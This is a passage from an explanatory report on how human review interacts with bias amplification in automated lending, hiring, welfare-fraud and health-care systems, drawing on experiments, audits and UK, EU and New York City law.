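Bias amplification is a pattern across many decisions, and a reviewer usually sees one decision at a time. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants from most areas but 20% of those from our applicant's postcode. Then about half of the wrong refusals in her postcode would have happened anywhere, and the bias caused the rest. An officer who opens one of these files may realize the applicant is creditworthy, but usually can't tell whether the bias caused the refusal.

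A standard statistical test would need about 200 creditworthy applicants from each area to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 20%. An officer might take years to see that many from one postcode.

The review queue can hide the pattern further. Everyone in it has a middling score, so applicants from her postcode look about as risky as the rest. The people most harmed by the postcode never reach the queue. An officer who compared the two areas using only reviewed files might conclude that the model treated them equally.

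The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem. An unbiased model that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both White candidates one time in six, so seeing this once is weak evidence of bias. Three times in a row would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that with random picks is 1 in 216, but each participant saw only one severely biased set of recommendations.

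An explanation of the score can show the officer part of the pattern. If the screen showed that the postcode had lowered our applicant's score from 0.75 to 0.45, the officer would at least know what to question. This would help less if the penalty came from dozens of weak features. The officer would also still have to act on the explanation. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment mostly did not, although the screen showed them the grades for gender and nationality.

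### Reviewers' skill and what they do with a score

An organization can improve its odds of catching AI mistakes by choosing good reviewers, at least for tasks where skill is easy to measure. Researchers led by David Dobolyi gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared their judgments with those of six facial-recognition systems. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that people varied widely in ability and that those with the highest scores agreed most with the systems. For some systems, agreement also depended on whether the faces were Black or white.

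Dobolyi argues that organizations should measure a reviewer's skill at the task, as they would a model's. But a skilled reviewer who sees faces much as the system does might miss some of the same errors. A lender could test its officers on old loans with known outcomes, though these would include only people it had approved.

Skilled reviewers can also misuse a model's prediction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew, although the two partly overlapped.

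That second mistake could amplify a bias. Suppose an officer starts with even odds that an applicant will default, and her postcode raises his estimate to 80%, or odds of four to one. The model also estimates an 80% chance of default because of her postcode. If the officer treats the two estimates as separate evidence, he will count the postcode twice, multiplying the odds to get 16 to one, or 94%.

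Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless such mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better for a person or the AI to decide a case alone than for a person to decide it after seeing the AI's prediction. For a lender, this would mean hiding the score from the officer, which prevents copying and double counting but leaves the officer's own biases in place. People who chose without AI treated racial groups evenly in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, but the unaided professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment favored women and Germans.

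### Training, guidance and feedback

Wilson and colleagues also tested something similar to workplace bias training. Participants took an implicit association test, which used reaction times to measure how strongly they linked race with social status. Half were assigned to take it before choosing candidates and half afterward. Among those who took it first, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs was about 13% higher, and preference for Asian candidates in low-status jobs was about 13% lower. Both differences went against the stereotypes.

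*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) suggests that companies could reduce bias by including such tests in hiring training. The evidence for this is weak. The order of the tasks had a significant effect on how choices differed between high- and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues also did not report a significant effect of task order on how closely people followed biased advice, which matters most for review.

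Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 professionals from their experiment who volunteered to talk. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. When their own view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. A loan officer who thinks the lender wants fewer loans in risky postcodes may therefore uphold a refusal even after recognizing that it is biased.

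The Commission's report recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, which would let them see patterns that are not visible in any single file. For example, a monthly summary might show an officer that she upholds 80% of refusals from one postcode and 60% from elsewhere. The recommendation came from the interviews and workshops, and the experiment did not test whether such feedback changes decisions.

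### How much of the bias review removes

The net share of biased errors that review fixes is the share that reaches a reviewer times the share of those that the reviewer reverses, minus any new errors the reviewer makes. Suppose a lender's model makes 200 biased refusals, half of them reach a loan officer, and the officer reverses half of those. If the officer makes no new errors, review fixes 50 of the 200, or a quarter. The experiments suggest that the share reversed could be much lower or somewhat higher than half, depending on what the officer can see.

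The queue also contains correct decisions. If there are 300 of these and the officer wrongly reverses 10%, that adds 30 errors. The total number of errors then falls by only 20, and the net correction is 10% instead of 25%. The table compares this officer with two others who see the same 400 files.

| Officer | Biased refusals reversed (of 100) | Correct decisions reversed (of 300) | Effect on total errors |
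|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses biased refusals more often | 50 | 30 | 20 fewer |
| Reverses 10% of everything | 10 | 30 | 20 more |
| Reverses 45% of everything | 45 | 135 | 90 more |

If the queue holds three correct decisions for every biased refusal, review reduces total errors only when the officer is more than three times as likely to reverse a biased refusal as a correct decision. The officer who overrides 45% of all decisions fixes almost as many biased refusals as the selective officer, but causes far more new errors. He would probably also narrow the gap between groups, because his decisions are close to a coin flip for everyone.

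This count gives all errors equal weight, whereas a lender might accept some extra defaults to avoid unfair refusals. However, the new errors may be biased. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

Better reviewers can improve only the second share. In the first example, an officer who never made a mistake would fix only 100 of the 200 biased refusals, because the other 100 never reach review. If stronger amplification meant that only a tenth of the 200 reached review, the same officer would fix 20.

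## Deployed systems and the law

None of the studies discussed here tested whether sending a deployed system's uncertain cases to people makes biased decisions rarer. Sargeant and colleagues list as future work even the simpler question of whether uncertainty warnings lead people to override a model more often for some groups than for others. The available records come from systems that involve people in other ways, but they can still show where a harm came from and whether the cases of the people affected would have looked uncertain.

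### Which cases reach a person

Many systems with human review refer high-scoring cases to a person, not uncertain ones. A welfare office that investigates everyone with a high fraud score checks the cases its model flags with most confidence, which uncertainty-based review would skip, but doesn't check those with low scores.

The effect of being referred to a person also depends on the system. A loan officer's review gives our applicant a second chance, but an investigation can itself harm the person being investigated.

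| System | Decided without a person | Sent to a person | What referral means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender with a review band | Scores far from one half | Scores near one half | A second look |
| US health-care algorithm | Top 3% enrolled, bottom 55% passed over | Everyone in between | A chance of extra care |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | Scores up to 0.56 | Scores above 0.56 | An investigation |
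| Hiring models from pymetrics | Scores below 0.5, usually rejected | Scores above 0.5 | A chance of an interview |

### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

US health systems use a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs who should get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

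The harm arose because the algorithm predicted future health-care costs instead of medical need. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. A measure that compares predictions with labels might therefore find no bias amplification.

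Suppose two patients have the same illness, but one struggles to get appointments. Her care costs $6,000 a year and the other patient's costs $10,000. A model that predicts these same costs for next year is right about both patients and can be confident about both. Its uncertainty is about cost, so an uncertainty threshold would not show that the first patient is being overlooked.

The algorithm's referral rule was more promising. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the algorithm automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment and referred those above the 55th. Enrollment in that middle range depended partly on the patient's doctor, according to the Longterm Wiki. A sick patient whose score fell from the 98th percentile to the 80th would lose automatic enrollment but could still reach a doctor, who can see illness directly, while a patient who fell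 below the 55th would not be referred. This band differed from a review band because it was very wide and its reviewers knew something about the correct target.

A developer can also check for a wrong target before deployment. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible targets, and reported that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased one. But this comparison requires someone to suggest alternative targets. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that audits usually start after an institution has chosen its target, so they want auditors to ask who chose it, what alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the real goal.

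### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam tried hard to build a fair model for predicting which welfare applications deserved investigation, but failed. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analyzed the attempt. The model, called Smart Check, used 15 features, none of which explicitly stated gender or ethnic background. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators, who could request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes.

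The original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, though the direction depends on the measure:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalize the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

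These figures also allow a rough check for bias amplification. They imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating, a gap of 13 percentage points, compared with 18 points in the model's flags. Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure comes to about 0.03, so the model somewhat strengthened the link between nationality and suspicion. The labels may already have been biased, since they came from past investigations and the city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation.

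To correct the model, the city changed how much each training example counted. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to everyone else. It did the reverse among the remaining applications. In tests on earlier applications, this removed much of the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

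The city then used the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. This time, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and it shelved the project in November 2023.

The cause of the reversal is unclear. A bias that changes direction between samples could come from noisy correlations, but the three months of applications might also differ from earlier ones by chance or because different people applied. The subjective labels are a separate problem, more like training a model to predict the wrong target.

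The published data also cannot show whether the wrongly flagged people would have looked uncertain, because privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual scores. Those scores would have been misleading anyway, because more than half of the training cases were labeled worth investigating, whereas the city's earlier process flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. If the true rates were 50% in training and 7% in the welfare population, and nothing else differed, a person who scored 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. A review band from 0.40 to 0.60 would contain people with a 5% to 10% chance, while people with a 50% chance would score about 0.93.

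According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, an employee of the city's enforcement department checked the applications flagged in the pilot. A careful employee could clear someone the model had wrongly flagged, but only by investigating her first. To spare people that investigation, the city would have needed a lighter check beforehand.

### Hiring tools that pass an overall audit

Averages can hide bias in hiring tools. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, a model trained on current employees' gameplay gives the applicant a score from 0 to 1.

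The study treats scores above 0.5 as "recommend" and scores below it as "do not recommend", following the vendor's advice, although some employers saw finer categories. No middle band of scores goes to review, so an applicant at 0.49 gets the same result as one at 0.01. With an average of 2,404 applications per position, a hiring manager is unlikely to consider either.

Across all positions, the vendor's models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Under the "four-fifths rule", American regulators look for statistically significant gaps where one group's rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, so the models passed as a whole.

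The results were worse when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. About 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the group they recommended most often, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

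An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs:

| Recommended | Black applicants | White applicants | Lower rate as a share of higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 | 50 | 71% |
| Finance job | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| Both jobs | 110 | 110 | 100% |

Both jobs fail the test, but the total looks perfectly even. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives a similar example in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) and says it is roughly what they found. However, fewer than 1% of positions failed the test for white applicants, so the result is probably due less to large gaps in opposite directions cancelling out than to the many positions with small gaps diluting the few with large ones.

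The vendor tries to remove bias from each model before using it, and outside researchers it funded confirmed this for seven models. As in Amsterdam, correcting a model during training did not guarantee fair results for real applicants.

Noisy correlations are a plausible cause. An employer might supply only 50 current employees as positive examples, while the games produce many features. Leino and colleagues found that, under similar conditions, training gives weak features too much weight. But the choice of target could also be a cause, since an applicant who plays the games like current employees is not necessarily good at the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability or the models' accuracy, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

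Their results also don't show whether the rejected applicants would have looked uncertain. The vendor's records contain every score, so a researcher could count how many people rejected from the failing positions scored between 0.40 and 0.50. If a tenth of all applications fell in that range, reviewers would have to read about 240 more files for an average position.

A recruiter who noticed that a model had misjudged an applicant would help her with only one job, because the same game results would continue to count against her elsewhere. The vendor reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served positions at more than one company. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, which is more than independent decisions would produce.

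### New York City's audit rule

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias. Lighthouse Reports says the requirement took effect in practice in July 2023, and Ragnedda and Ruiu describe it as still in force in August 2026.

The city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the official example seems to merge these data into one calculation, which could hide the gaps they found, so they recommend measuring each position separately. They also cite research on "null compliance", which found that the law has had limited effect because employers have discretion over whether it applies to them.

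An audit of this kind compares how often a tool recommends people from each group. It doesn't measure how confident the model was or whether a recruiter changed the outcome, so a good result is not evidence that human review works.

Federal law also looks at individual jobs. A failed four-fifths test can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. A 2025 executive order has made the future of this approach uncertain. Vendors may face claims too. *Mobley v. Workday* was brought by a man who says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs. Dunham reports that the judge has ruled that Workday, a software company, can count as an employer under federal discrimination law.

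### How a neutral threshold can discriminate

Applying the same uncertainty threshold to everyone can still break UK equality law, according to Sargeant and colleagues' analysis of lending and criminal justice. In their examples, a person makes every decision, and the software withholds predictions that are too uncertain.

Applicants with confident predictions then get a decision informed by the model, while the others wait longer and their outcomes depend more on which loan officer they get. A group with thinner credit files would have uncertain predictions more often, even if its members were just as creditworthy as other applicants.

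Sargeant and colleagues think this is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because entropy depends on many things besides group membership. The greater risk is indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which a court would assess in three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a rule that applies to everyone, here the uncertainty threshold.
2. She shows that it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage.
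3. The lender can defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as making fewer mistakes.

The lender may struggle with the third step. It would need evidence that officers make fewer errors without the prediction and would have to explain why a less discriminatory option was not good enough. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups, or showing the prediction with a warning.

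Recalibration could increase a minority group's share of slow, manual decisions. Correcting the scores of the 100 minority applicants in the earlier example from 0.20 to 0.50 would move all of them into the review band. That is much better for them than automatic rejection, but a court or regulator that looked only at referral rates might think the corrected model was less fair.

Public bodies, unlike private lenders, have a further duty to consider equality before and during the use of a system. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The finding did not require proof that the software was biased.

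### Showing the prediction with a warning

Sargeant and colleagues prefer selective friction, which shows every prediction and flags the uncertain ones. Everyone goes through the same process, and the officer loses no information. They consider this easier to defend in court but acknowledge that its effect on the quality of decisions is uncertain.

The warning can do harm when the model's prediction favors approval. For example, if the model gives an applicant a 0.55 chance of repaying, an officer may see the warning and refuse her. If officers do this more often to applicants from one group, the warning harms people it should protect.

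An officer could also use the warning to approve someone like our applicant at 0.45. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this would happen reliably. They cite a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most human overrides were either no better than random or favored groups that were already better off. They describe the overrides as lenders', but the study examined judges' bail decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about lending.

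In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided the reports included written warnings about the tool's limits. Sargeant and colleagues think these warnings are unlikely to make judges more skeptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and the score still influences them once they have seen it.

The legal argument also conflicts with some of the experimental evidence. Agarwal and colleagues' study of radiologists supports letting a person decide without seeing the prediction, but Sargeant and colleagues consider that design legally riskier. A lender would need to test both designs on its own officers and compare their decisions across groups.

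If our applicant's score were 0.12, either design would show her prediction without a flag, and an officer might take the missing flag as a sign that the refusal was sound.

### The right to ask for a person

UK data-protection law lets some people challenge errors that a system makes with high confidence. Sargeant and colleagues explain that, after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the law generally permits fully automated decisions with significant effects, unless they rely on especially sensitive data such as health records. But the organization must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene.

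These safeguards apply when a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". Our applicant would have a right to human review if the lender's software refused her at 0.12. The review could catch errors that an uncertainty threshold misses, but only if she asks for it. She may not suspect an error, since she cannot see that her postcode caused the refusal.

If her score were 0.45, a loan officer would make the decision and these safeguards might not apply. Exempting such decisions makes sense if the officer really examines her file, but it also gives lenders a reason to add a person who accepts whatever the model recommends. The law does not yet clearly define meaningful involvement, though ministers have the power to do so. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the model's uncertainty, whether the system showed a warning, and why the officer agreed or disagreed.

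### What the EU will require

The EU AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit assessment, but most of those rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, moved the deadline for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline is now 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

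Once the rules apply, *Article 10* of the EU AI Act will require developers to properly manage their design choices and how they collect and prepare data. They will also have to examine the data for possible biases and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act's new *Article 4a* lets developers use sensitive personal data for this purpose when strictly necessary. This could matter a great deal because many methods for finding biased errors need group labels.

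Examining the data is not enough to find bias amplification, however, because a developer must also compare the model's predictions with the data.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and ignore or reverse its output. For lending and hiring, the article does not specify which cases a person must review. A lender could have its officers review uncertain cases as part of its oversight, but this would not show that they can recognize a biased refusal.

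A European standard may eventually make the duties on bias more specific. The German standards body DIN lists the draft, prEN 18283, dated November 2026, under the title *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). The draft covers bias in data and bias from algorithms and design choices, so it should also cover bias amplification. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes it as a harmonized standard still in development. Once the EU formally publishes such a standard, regulators will presume that a system that meets it also meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's timeline lists only one published so far, on quality management.

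The draft's summary includes bias that the developer and the organization using the system do not want "according to their specification". This wording covers an unwanted link between postcode and refusal well, but it may cover a wrong target less well. The health-care algorithm, for example, was specified to predict costs, and it did that about equally well for both groups.
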